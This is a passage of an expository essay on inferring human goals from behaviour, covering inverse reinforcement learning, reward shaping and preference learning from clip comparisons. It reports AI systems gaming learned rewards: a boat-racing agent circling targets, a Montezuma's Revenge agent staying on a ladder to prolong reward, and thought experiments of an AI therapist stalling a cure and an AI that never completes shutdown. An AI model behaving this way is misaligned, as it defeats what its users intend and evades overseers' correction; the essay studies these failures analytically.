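Assuming noisy rationality is fairly safe in one respect. If a person takes the best action more often than any other in every state, and has some chance of taking each of the others, the observer learns which behaviour is best for them, whatever the exact pattern of their slips. But systematic errors break this condition. The dieter eats the cake every midnight, so the observer's guarantee fails in just the state where she needs help. If the observer also wants to rank all the ways of behaving, not only find the best, the person has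 to be noisily rational in exactly the assumed way, except for the amount of noise. Assuming perfect rationality leaves no room for any deviation.

Mistakes about patience are more troublesome. In these models, a reward loses a fixed share of its worth with each step of delay. Skalse and Abate found that an observer who has this share wrong cannot guarantee finding exactly the right goals, but they presumed that a small mistake would lead to similar goals. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that the goals can be very different. They measured the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behaviour in the same way. However small the mistake about patience, the observer cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance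 at which the two are nearly unrelated. The same holds for small mistakes about how the world responds to a person's actions.

For example, suppose a man can have one prize now, worth 89.5 to him, or another next year, worth 100. He counts next year's rewards at 0.9 of their full worth, so waiting is worth 90 and he slightly prefers it. An observer correctly infers from how often he waits that waiting is better by 0.5. The observer also knows that the later prize is worth 100, but wrongly believes that he counts next year's rewards at 0.91, so it values waiting at 91 and the prize now at 90.5. At his real rate of 0.9, waiting is worth only 90, so the observer's estimate of 90.5 makes taking the prize now seem better, although he prefers to wait.

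He would lose only half a unit, but the measure of distance ignores the size of rewards, so a reversed preference counts fully even if the difference in reward is small. The theorem also concerns the worst possible reward function, whereas Chan and colleagues averaged over simulated worlds. That is why an error model with the wrong strength did reasonably well for them. Their result is encouraging for a shopping assistant that people can correct, but Skalse and Abate's worst case would be more relevant to an AI that nobody could correct. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the set of possible goals could remove the bad cases, but somebody then has to make sure that the set still includes the person's real goal.

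### Learners and imperfect demonstrators

These experiments used small grids and simulated people, and current AI systems could handle much larger problems. More recent work has mostly changed the assumption about error rather than removed it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. It assumes either that the person's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy disappears over time, or that their behaviour settles into noisy rationality. Under each assumption, it proves that some methods of inferring the goal have guarantees and that others cannot have any. These assumptions seem to fit someone learning chess, but they fit the lottery player less well, because he may buy tickets for forty years without improving.

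Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a theory of how people go wrong. They require only an upper limit εₖ on how far each demonstrator k falls short. If dₖ records how often that person takes each action in each state, a reward function r remains possible only if

(the best total any behaviour could earn under r) − (the total dₖ earns under r) ≤ εₖ

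for every demonstrator. Each new person can rule out more reward functions and never brings one back. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining set can come close to the goals of a perfect demonstrator even if nobody in the data is nearly perfect, provided that the demonstrators cover enough different behaviour and the limits are nearly exact.

A reward function that gives the same reward to everything always passes this test, because under it nobody falls short. It makes everyone indifferent, like the dieter in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to avoid choosing it. Someone also has to set the limits, and a limit that is too strict excludes the true goal. A robotics company can judge its operators' skill because it knows what the job is, but nobody can say how far a person falls short in life without some idea of what that person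 is trying to do.

Assuming people are roughly rational can still be very useful. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a system that learned the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The assumption suits this case because drivers know roughly where they are going and have little temptation to take a slow road. Rawat and Rust also show that economists and AI researchers independently arrived at almost the same mathematics for inferring preferences, and that both usually assume rational choosers. The economists who dropped that assumption had to specify which choices they would trust as evidence of preferences.

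### Price tags with the tax included

In most American shops, the price on the shelf leaves out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. In *Salience and Taxation* (2009), Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft tested whether shoppers take this tax into account. For three weeks in 2006, they added tags to about 750 products in a Californian grocery store, including cosmetics and deodorants, showing the price with the 7.375 per cent tax included. The tags didn't change the price at the till, so a perfectly rational shopper who already knew the tax would have ignored them.

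Sales of these products fell by about 8 per cent relative to other products in the store and to similar products in nearby stores. Given how demand normally responded to prices, a shelf price increase as large as the tax would have cut sales by about 12 per cent. Shoppers had therefore been reacting to only about a third of the tax before the tags appeared. A survey found that most of them knew which products were taxable, so the main problem seems to have been inattention rather than ignorance. Similarly, alcohol taxes included in the posted price reduced drinking more than those added at the till.

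To work out how taxes affect people's welfare, Chetty and colleagues assumed that shoppers' choices reveal what they want when the full price is in plain view. The assumption is modest and plausible, because a shopper who ignores the tax spends more than they intended, and few would call that a preference. But the sales figures alone don't prove it. Perhaps the tags irritated people or made them unusually conscious of tax for a few weeks. A shopper may also have sensibly decided that adding 7 per cent to the price of a deodorant isn't worth the effort. The economists had good reasons to trust the choices made with the new tags, but those reasons come from knowledge about price tags and shoppers, not from the sales figures.

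### Trusting only what people never reverse

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to rely as little as possible on such decisions. They describe a choice by the available options and the "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that affect what a person picks but should not affect what is good for them. Examples include the kind of price tag and sometimes the moment of choice. Bernheim and Rangel call option x unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary conditions.

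This relation can't be circular. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, a person offered all three couldn't choose y because x is available, z because y is, or x because z is. They would have to choose nothing, but the method assumes that they choose something from every set. For the man in the thread under *Optimization* who kept changing his mind about security, Bernheim and Rangel's method would therefore leave security and the street unranked rather than rank them in a circle.

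That caution is also the method's main weakness. A shopper who buys the deodorant when the price tag leaves out tax, but not when the tag includes it, has no unambiguous preference. Alice prefers the café from a distance and the doughnuts from close up, so the method can't rank them. An AI that followed it would never override a preference on weak evidence, but it could offer little help in the situations where people most want it.

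Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an economist to discard some choices, such as those made by someone who has misunderstood the options. They call the remaining choices the welfare-relevant domain. The method favours leaving the deodorant on the shelf if the economist discards choices made under the plain tag, and buying it if the economist discards the others. Bernheim and Rangel suggest using psychology and neuroscience to find out when people have misperceived the facts. This works best for false beliefs. A brain scan may show that Alice feels a strong craving outside the doughnut shop, but the craving could either interfere with what she wants or be part of it.

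### Is there a rational chooser inside?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question the search for the preferences beneath people's errors in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this model, the agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts them before the person acts. Economists then try to work out what the agent would choose without the shell. Infante and colleagues find no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

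Suppose customers in a cafeteria choose whichever of cake and fruit comes first on the counter. A customer who reasons perfectly and knows all about the effect of position may still find the cake more appealing when it comes first. Better reasoning therefore need not produce one ranking of cake and fruit that holds wherever they are placed. An economist who says that position distorts the customer's real preference is assuming that such a ranking must exist, and that assumption does not come from the psychology.

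This is a serious objection to the restaurant program, which assumes that Alice has fixed utilities and can only infer what they are. It also applies to Lockwood and colleagues' unbiased lottery buyer. The objection is weaker when the mistake is a false belief. Someone who walks to a noodle shop that turns out to be closed has made a mistake by their own lights, and we can say so without assuming that their preferences are complete and consistent. The shopper who forgot the tax is a similar case.

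Temptation is much harder. Alice knows the same facts at the start of her walk as she does outside the doughnut shop, and her only mistake in reasoning is about what she would do later. The program treats her earlier preference as the true one because its designers removed the discounting from her preferences. Many people would agree, and Alice herself might after lunch. But if Infante and colleagues are right, she may have no settled ranking of the café and the doughnuts, in which case the figure between 9.6 and 12 is partly a product of the method used to calculate it.

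## Why one set of circumstances cannot separate ends from means

Alice may or may not have settled goals, but suppose an observer studies a woman who does, and who plans well and knows her surroundings. The observer also knows how she plans, so the problem of the unknown planner that Armstrong and Mindermann describe does not arise. Even then, her behaviour in one set of surroundings does not show which of the things she pursues are ends and which are means.

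### A walk to the well

The woman is two steps from a well. At each step she can walk or wait, and once she reaches the water she can drink. Her reward is 10 for drinking and 0 for everything else. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward to her by β = 0.9. Being at the water is worth 10, being halfway is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and being at the start is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. These are the values of the states, but her reward function contains only the 10 for drinking.

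Rawat and Rust give a formula for other reward functions that would produce the same behaviour:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a)·h(s′) − h(s), summing over the states s′ that might come next.

Here r(s, a) is her real reward for taking action a in state s, and p(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The function h assigns each state an arbitrary number. The middle term adds the expected value of h at the next state, discounted because she reaches it one step later. The last term subtracts the value of h at her current state.

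The bonus for reaching a state exactly cancels the penalty applied there one step later. Over a whole plan, only the first penalty is left, and it is the same whatever she does. If h is 8.1 at the start, every plan from there scores 8.1 lower, so the best plan is still the best. Engineers call this reward shaping and use it to guide a learning robot without changing which behaviour is best.

Let h be the value of each state: 8.1 at the start, 9 halfway, 10 at the water and 0 once she has drunk. Walking from the start then earns 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, and waiting there earns 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81. The other rewards are calculated the same way.

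| Where she is | What she does | Real reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Walks | 0 | 0 |
| Start | Waits | 0 | −0.81 |
| Halfway | Walks | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | Waits | 0 | −0.9 |
| At the water | Drinks | 10 | 0 |
| At the water | Waits | 0 | −1 |

Under the alternative reward, a drink is worth no more to her than a step along the path, and she keeps going because she dislikes waiting. This happens whenever h is the value function, because the best action in each state then earns 0 and any other action earns minus the long-run value she would lose by taking it. The reward for a step already includes all its consequences, so every useful step looks preferable for its own sake, and a woman who never thought beyond her next step would behave in the same way.

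Suppose someone lays a pipe to the start, so that she will have water at the next step if she waits there. If she wants water, waiting is now worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and walking is still worth 8.1, so she will stay. If the alternative reward is right, waiting still carries a penalty of 0.81 and walking carries none, so she will walk on to the well. An observer cannot tell which prediction to trust from what she did before the pipe arrived.

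Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the formula covers every alternative if the woman is noisily rational. For any values the observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function fits her behaviour. Counting the numbers makes this plausible. The well example has four states, including the one in which she has already drunk. With two actions in each state, her reward function has eight numbers. Her behaviour supplies only four, because the probabilities of the two actions in a state add up to one. That leaves four free numbers, one per state. A perfectly rational woman would reveal even less, as the tea drinker does by never choosing coffee.

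An observer can also easily choose the wrong reward function by accident. If she walks 70 per cent of the time and waits 30 per cent, the observer can set the reward for walking at log 0.7 and the reward for waiting at log 0.3. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial recipe always fits a noisily rational person perfectly. It is the version of the formula in which h is the value function, so it treats every means as an end. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods of inverse reinforcement learning implicitly model people as short-sighted in this way.

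Watching her for longer does not help. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that, for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the squared error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded episodes. But they weight each error by how much it affects behaviour, so an error that does not change what she does adds nothing to the measured error.

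### Changing the circumstances

The pipe example suggests observing her in different circumstances. Her behaviour in each set of circumstances is consistent with a family of possible reward functions, and her real one must belong to all of these families. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to a constant, and adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change her choices. They assume that she wants the same things in both environments and is noisily rational to a known degree. The observer must also know her full policy, her discount factor β and what her actions lead to.

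In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a computable test for whether environments are "sufficiently different". Two environments at the well give eight equations for eight unknowns, which are the values of each state in each environment. Seven equations must be independent, since the harmless constant accounts for the remaining unknown. With a pipe at the start, only five are independent, so the environments fail the test.

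Seeing her stay by the pipe therefore rules out the alternative reward in the table, but not every alternative. h must now have the same value at the start as at the water, but it can still have any value halfway or after the drink. The observer could predict what she would do if the pipe worked only half the time, but not if there were a second pipe at the halfway point. The new environment could pass the test by having pipes in both places and making her thirsty again at the start after each drink.

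Rolland and colleagues also show that an observer can sometimes predict behaviour in a third environment without knowing the exact reward function, as with the unreliable pipe. But such a prediction doesn't establish which things are ends.

A difference in patience can distinguish the two reward functions in the table as well as a difference in surroundings can. With β = 0.9, walking from the start is better than waiting by 0.81 under both. For a less patient woman with β = 0.5, walking is better by 1.25 if she wants water, but still only by 0.81 under the alternative. (These figures ignore the small effect of later slips.) If both women have the same goals, the observer can tell the two rewards apart by how often the less patient one waits. The well example passes Rolland and colleagues' test for this case without any pipe.

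But the observer has to know how patient each woman is, and Skalse and Abate showed that a small mistake about patience can badly distort the inferred goals. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that eases this problem. Observing people who plan over different lengths of time can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors, which measure their patience.

All these methods measure how much she wants something by how often she fails to choose it, so it matters why she sometimes waits. Economists usually assume that she has passing wishes that nobody else can see, such as a wish to rest her feet. Machine-learning researchers often assume that she gets some reward from varying her behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard versions of these two models give the same probability to every sequence of actions, so their forecasts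 are identical. But if she waited because her feet hurt, she got what she wanted that day, and an AI that hurried her along would not have helped her.

### Assumptions in place of a second environment

Researchers who have data from only one environment usually narrow the possible rewards by assumption. One way is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is already known. If the observer knows that waiting is worth 0 in every state, only the real reward in the table remains possible. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serial fiction online, in which the researchers assumed that a reader gets 0 from giving up on a story. They warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous". If the woman enjoys the rest she gets from waiting, the method will still fit her behaviour perfectly but get her rewards wrong.

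Another method assumes that rewards depend only on the state and not on the action. Walking and waiting at the start must then earn the same, which again rules out the alternative reward. Rawat and Rust describe a test on a simulated four-legged robot in which researchers disabled two of its legs. A robot trained with an imitation method failed completely, because the reward it had learned was tied to how the intact body moved. A robot trained with a method that separated the reward from those movements found a new way to crawl. The proof for this second method requires that the outcome of every action is certain and that rewards depend only on the state. Those conditions may suit a robot that has to get somewhere, but they suit a lottery player much less, since he may enjoy playing whether or not he wins.

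Rolland and colleagues consider a third restriction, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features, such as water and rest. The weights are easier to find when there are fewer features. But someone has to choose the features, and if they leave out the company at the well, they could misread a woman who goes there to see her friends.

Even the theorem about two environments assumes that her reward depends only on where she is and what she does, not on where the action leads. Suppose she also enjoys getting closer to water, by exactly the amounts that the shaping formula adds. When the pipe brings water to her, she enjoys that too, so she stays at the start just as she would if she wanted only the water. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and others that this kind of bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. No change to the pipes could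 therefore reveal it. This problem is much milder than the one in the table, because an AI that included the bonus would still rank all her plans correctly.

### Has history varied enough?

The mathematics supports Nesov's complaint about observing people in their current circumstances, because in one environment any state on the way to a goal can look like a goal. The mathematics also suggests that he may have been too pessimistic about the world as a whole. People have lived in deserts and in cities, through famine and plenty, with and without piped water. If they all want the same things, an AI that knew all of human history would have many environments to compare.

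Rawat and Rust describe a study in which economists had too little of such variation. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax had changed so little that the researchers could not tell from past sales what a large cut would do. They had to model what car buyers want and calculate the effect from that. In at least one field experiment, a model of this kind, fitted only to the untreated group, accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. But these models include assumptions about preferences, so their success is evidence that researchers can make good assumptions about people, and doesn't show that they could do without them.

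Cultural variety is less useful than it looks, because the theorem assumes that people want the same things in each environment. Upbringing affects tastes, as Lewis noted with his example of raw eel. If people in two villages behave differently, the observer has to decide whether they have different goals or the same goals in different surroundings. If their goals can differ without limit, the observer can learn nothing about the first village from the second. Comparing one woman before and after the pipe arrives is safer, but her goals may change too, since she might discover that she misses the walk.

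Some means have also accompanied people's ends in every society. Staying alive, for example, helps with almost any goal. Parents who risk their lives for their children show that they care about something more than staying alive, but not how much they value life for itself and how much for what it lets them do.

Some wants also stay hidden however many environments we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for rewards that may depend on something that changes regardless of what the person does, such as the weather. Suppose two women are alike except that one gets an extra reward of 5 on every dry day and the other gets it on every wet day, whatever they do. They will make the same choices. Carrying an umbrella would show that a woman dislikes getting wet, but not that she dislikes rain. Lewis's Karl, who might have wished happiness or misery on strangers he would never hear of, was in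 a similar position. Such wants don't affect what people do while they have no power over the things concerned, but they would matter a great deal to an AI that could control the weather or reach the strangers.

An optimist can reply that Nesov's AI knows all the facts, so it could calculate what the woman would do if someone laid a pipe, even if nobody ever does. This greatly increases the number of environments available to the AI, and it is a good reason not to treat the limits of the historical record as final.

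But the AI also has to decide what stays the same when the circumstances change. It could describe the woman's situation as "at the start, with no pipe" before the change and "at the start, with a pipe" afterwards. These are then two states in one larger environment, and the shaping formula applies to that environment too, with a separate value of h for each state. The pipe is informative only if the AI assumes that standing at the start is worth the same to her with or without it. That assumption is usually sensible, although some people prefer water from a well. To make it, the AI needs to know which differences matter to people, and that knowledge could come from a human-specific starting point.

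### What people believe about their circumstances

The woman also has to know about the pipe. If nobody has told her, she will walk to the well as before, and an observer who assumes that she knows will conclude that she likes walking. The positive results all assume that the observer knows what the person expects each action to do.

The problem is much harder when the person's beliefs are also unknown. Rawat and Rust calculate that, with four states and two actions, an observer who has to infer rewards, beliefs and patience together faces 37 unknowns but still gets only four numbers from behaviour. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Some newer methods learn directly from records of what happened after each action instead of modelling the surroundings, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods implicitly rely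 on the same assumption.

Wrong beliefs make a person hard to predict even when the observer can see what she is trying to achieve. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this problem for AI systems. They assume that a system picks the action it expects to work best, and that it has correctly learned what its actions do in its training environment. The observer can see the results of the system's decisions and how good they are by the system's own measure, but not its model of the world.

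In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatment A, which helps 40 per cent of patients, and treatment B, which helps 60 per cent. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the disease that agree on everything the AI has seen. In one model, A would help 20 per cent of the new patients and B would help 80 per cent. In the other, A would help 80 per cent and B would help 40 per cent. An AI that aims to help as many patients as possible would choose B if it had learned the first model and A if it had learned the second, but its past decisions do not show which one it learned.

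Bellot and colleagues show that past behaviour can still set exact limits on how strongly the AI could prefer one treatment to the other. The limits are narrower if the new situation was already common in training, and can be narrower still if the AI has also learned what its actions do in other environments. Sometimes they rule out a decision altogether. But if the AI knows only that something about the patients will change, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI with a hidden goal that differs from the one the observer can measure. Nobody can then predict its choices in a new environment without assuming some connection between the two goals, and in Nesov's case the goal is hidden from the start.

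An observer who already knows the goal can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about their chances of winning when they serve in different directions. To do this, the researchers assumed that a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0, and they limited the forms the beliefs could take. They concluded that the players serve less well than they could because their beliefs are distorted. The researchers could take the goal from the rules of tennis, but an observer of the woman at the well has no such rules.

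## What goes wrong when means are learned as ends

An observer who can't fully separate ends from means might settle for getting the ends roughly right. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what happens when an AI pursues those approximate ends as hard as it can.

They begin with a woman, also named Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

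An assistant that gets this wrong does Alice only mild harm, because it gives her something she would have chosen anyway. The harm can be worse in other cases. Marklund and colleagues show that in some environments an AI rewarded for useful steps never reaches the person's ends, so we can't assume that it will get there by taking the steps a person would take.

### Mixing value into reward

In their model, each state s has a true reward r(s), and the AI maximises a proxy r̂(s), an estimate of r(s). V*(s) is the value of the state to someone who acts optimally from then on. Because the task never ends, total reward could grow without limit, so V* adds up only the amounts by which future rewards exceed or fall short of the best long-run average.

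The proxy conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some positive number c, some number k and some β that is above 0 and at most 1. Multiplying every reward by c or adding k doesn't change which policies are best, so only β matters. Marklund and colleagues call it the degree of conflation. If β is 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward to one part value. If β is 1, the AI treats value as reward.

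In the example of the woman at the well, an AI that completely conflated means with ends would treat the value of each state as its reward. It would lead her to the water but never let her drink, because she could collect a reward of 10 at every step by standing there. Reward shaping avoids this by taking back each bonus one step later.

### The three-state example

The paper's main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to move takes the AI to the instrumental state with probability ε. The reward there is −1. Moving from the instrumental state leads to the terminal state, where the reward is M. The AI then always returns to the common state.

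Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. The best policy is to always move. On average, the AI then spends 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 every 102 steps, so its average reward is 19/102, or about 0.19. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental state and stay there, which earns −1 at every step.

Now suppose the proxy assigns 1 to the instrumental state and is otherwise correct. An AI that always moves collects 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. An AI that stays in the instrumental state collects 1 per step, so an AI that maximises the proxy will stay. Its true average is −1, the lowest possible. This happens even though the proxy correctly scores the terminal state far above the other two, because the AI can be there only about once in 102 steps.

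Even slight conflation of means with ends can produce such a proxy. In the table, the common state has a value and a proxy reward of 0, a choice that only shifts those two rows by a constant.

| | Common | Instrumental | Terminal | Average if the AI always moves | Average if it stays in the instrumental state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward r | 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 |
| Value V* | 0 | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | 18.63 |
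| Proxy with β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 |

The instrumental state is one step away from the large reward, so its value is nearly as high as the terminal state's. A tenth of that value is enough to outweigh the penalty for being there. In this example, any β above about 0.06 traps the AI.

An AI that stays in the instrumental state collects roughly βM − 1 per step from the proxy, while one that keeps moving collects roughly εM. Staying therefore collects more once β exceeds about 1/M + ε, a threshold that falls as M grows and ε shrinks. With M at 1,000 and ε at 1/1,000, a β of just over 0.002 is enough.

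Marklund and colleagues state this generally for the three-state example in their Theorem 1. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof, in an extended version by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For β = 0.1, the proof therefore requires M to exceed 900, although the table shows that 20 can be enough.

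This is a problem for the idea that a starting point only has to be roughly right. Nesov had in mind an AI that improves its picture of what people want, which the AI in the example never does. But if such an AI settled into the instrumental state before the corrections came, the rough version would already have caused harm.

### How learning from comparisons produces conflation

Designers sometimes add rewards for means by hand. In one boat-racing game, they rewarded an AI for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. In a 1998 experiment, an AI rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its goal learned to ride around the goal indefinitely.

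Learning the reward from people was supposed to avoid such mistakes. In a common method, which Paul Christiano and others popularised in 2017, people watch pairs of short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer. The learner assumes that a person chooses clip A over clip B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)),

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards within the clips. It then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely.

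But people also consider where a clip leads. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, points out that a chess player cares about protecting the queen only because it helps to win the game. Shown two short clips of play, the player would still choose the one in which the queen survives. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. One clip stops just before the crash, and in the other the car escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the scrape carries a penalty and the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

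Suppose people score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is its reward so far plus the value V* of the state in which it ends. If two one-step clips begin in the same state, that state contributes equally to both scores, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in V* between the final states. The learner's model doesn't include people looking ahead, so it attributes the whole difference to reward.

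With the numbers in the table, a person choosing between a clip that moves from the common state to the instrumental state and one that stays in the common state would pick the move practically every time. With enough comparisons, the learned reward for the instrumental state is 18.63 higher than for the common state, when the true reward is 1 lower. If the choice is between moving from the instrumental state to the terminal state and staying in the instrumental state, the person picks the move about 77 per cent of the time. The learned reward for the terminal state is therefore only 1.19 higher than for the instrumental state, when the true reward is 21 higher.

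This always happens when the learner has unlimited data, all the pairs are one-step clips from a shared starting state, and chains of comparisons link all the states (Theorem 2). The learned reward is then V* plus a constant, so β is 1. An AI that maximises this reward in the three-state example gets the worst possible average (Theorem 3). M no longer has to be large. When ε is 1/100, any M above about 1.01 is enough.

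Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the learner learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be disastrous too, though the theorems about learning cover only one-step clips. More answers of the same kind don't help, because the learner misinterprets the answers it already has.

### When it is dangerous

Confusing means with ends is dangerous in this example because the AI can't often visit a certain state with a high reward, but it can easily and often visit another state that has a high value and a reward well below average. A miser is roughly the human equivalent. Money has value because of what it can buy, but he can keep it indefinitely by never buying anything.

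The paper's best real example comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and others, an AI with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, first for a minute and then for longer. A reward function learned from comparisons of professional transcripts would probably reward each short success. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the AI could collect more reward by repeating the first exercise forever. The company would presumably notice and fix this, but the AI might then get stuck at another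 intermediate goal. Similarly, if people want an AI to shut down, a reward function that conflates means with ends rewards it for steps towards shutting down, and it may keep taking such steps without ever shutting down.

Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem for later work. They think their definition of conflation is too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*. They offer the therapist and shutdown cases as thought experiments and call for studies of how often the problem arises in real environments. The three-state example is also deliberately harsh, because the AI can remain in the instrumental state forever and nobody intervenes.

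An AI could also make the opposite mistake and treat ends as means. Evolution seems to have given people a desire for food and play because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Many people now want them for their own sake, and they are not confusing a means with an end. An AI that traced every desire back to its original purpose would discard real ends, so a desire's history isn't enough to classify it.

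### Choice models that include foresight

The obvious remedy is to give the learner a better model of how people choose. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its total regret. The regret at each step is the value of the state minus the value of taking the action shown.

They tested this on people recruited online, who first learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and bonuses for roads, roadblocks and coins. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or been too inattentive, the researchers had 50 participants, who had made 1,812 choices between clips.

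They scored each model by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, the standard model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50, 54 and 57 per cent. When the difference in reward between two clips was held fixed, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position. So people do look ahead, although neither model predicts their choices very well.

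Given enough of the answers, both the standard model and the regret model led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model did so more often with small samples. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the standard model. Without these, the standard model did worse than random driving.

The researchers could compute regret only because they had told the participants what to want, in dollars. They also had to assume that people can recognise good decisions, which requires people to know how the world works and what the best plan is. That assumption may be fair for a delivery game after some practice, but it is much less plausible for the problems people most want an AI's help with.

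Regret also doesn't fully separate ends from means. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices of this kind identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, but not necessarily the true one itself. At the well, waiting at the start has a regret of 0.81 whether the woman wants water or dislikes waiting. She would make the same choices between clips in both cases, so the learner still couldn't predict what she would do when the pipe arrived.

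If people judge by regret but the learner uses the standard model, the damage can be small. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the learner then recovers the negative of each action's regret. This is the alternative reward from the well example, which preserves the best behaviour but becomes dangerous when the estimates are slightly off. If errors give some loop of actions a small positive total, an AI that adds up reward over time can go round that loop for ever. An AI that takes the highest-scoring action at each step avoids this problem.

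The standard model is harmless here but disastrous in Theorem 2, even though in predictable surroundings regret and bootstrapped return rank clips with the same starting state the same way. The difference is whether the learned reward can depend on the action. Knox and colleagues allow this, so the learner can record a poor choice as a penalty on the action. In Theorem 2 the reward depends only on the state, so the learner has to credit the states themselves. Assuming that rewards depend only on states ruled out the alternative reward at the well, but with the wrong model of choice it leads the learner to mistake a state's value for its reward.

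### Learning the reward and the expectations together

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models people's foresight without assuming that it is accurate. The learner scores a clip by Σ r + V(last state), where Σ r is the reward within the clip and V(last state) is the reward the person expects to follow. It infers both r and V from people's choices.

In one of their examples, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it moving left to the edge, and a slightly longer clip shows it making progress towards the treasure. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps round, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, prefers the first clip. A learner that uses the correct layout of the grid and models people as judging by regret will infer a large reward on the left. The bootstrapped model can instead give the left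 edge a high V and leave the reward at the treasure.

The guarantee depends on two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between whole futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that the person imagines what follows each clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under these axioms, some pair of r and V fits the person's choices between clips, and that the r in any such pair correctly ranks whole futures.

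They tried the method on two simulated people with the same goal, one of whom believed that a 5-by-5 grid wrapped round. From three-step clips, the learner recovered the same reward function for both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons, a lot for a grid of 25 squares, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was even slower when the expected future mattered more.

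Comparing clips that end in the same state speeds this up, because the expected future is the same for both and cancels out. It is also a direct way to separate means from ends. For example, the woman could choose between a clip in which she takes the last step to the well and one in which she waits at the well for as long as that step takes. Both end with her at the water, so she should have no preference if she wants only the water, but should choose the first if she enjoys the walk.

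### What the remedy assumes about beliefs

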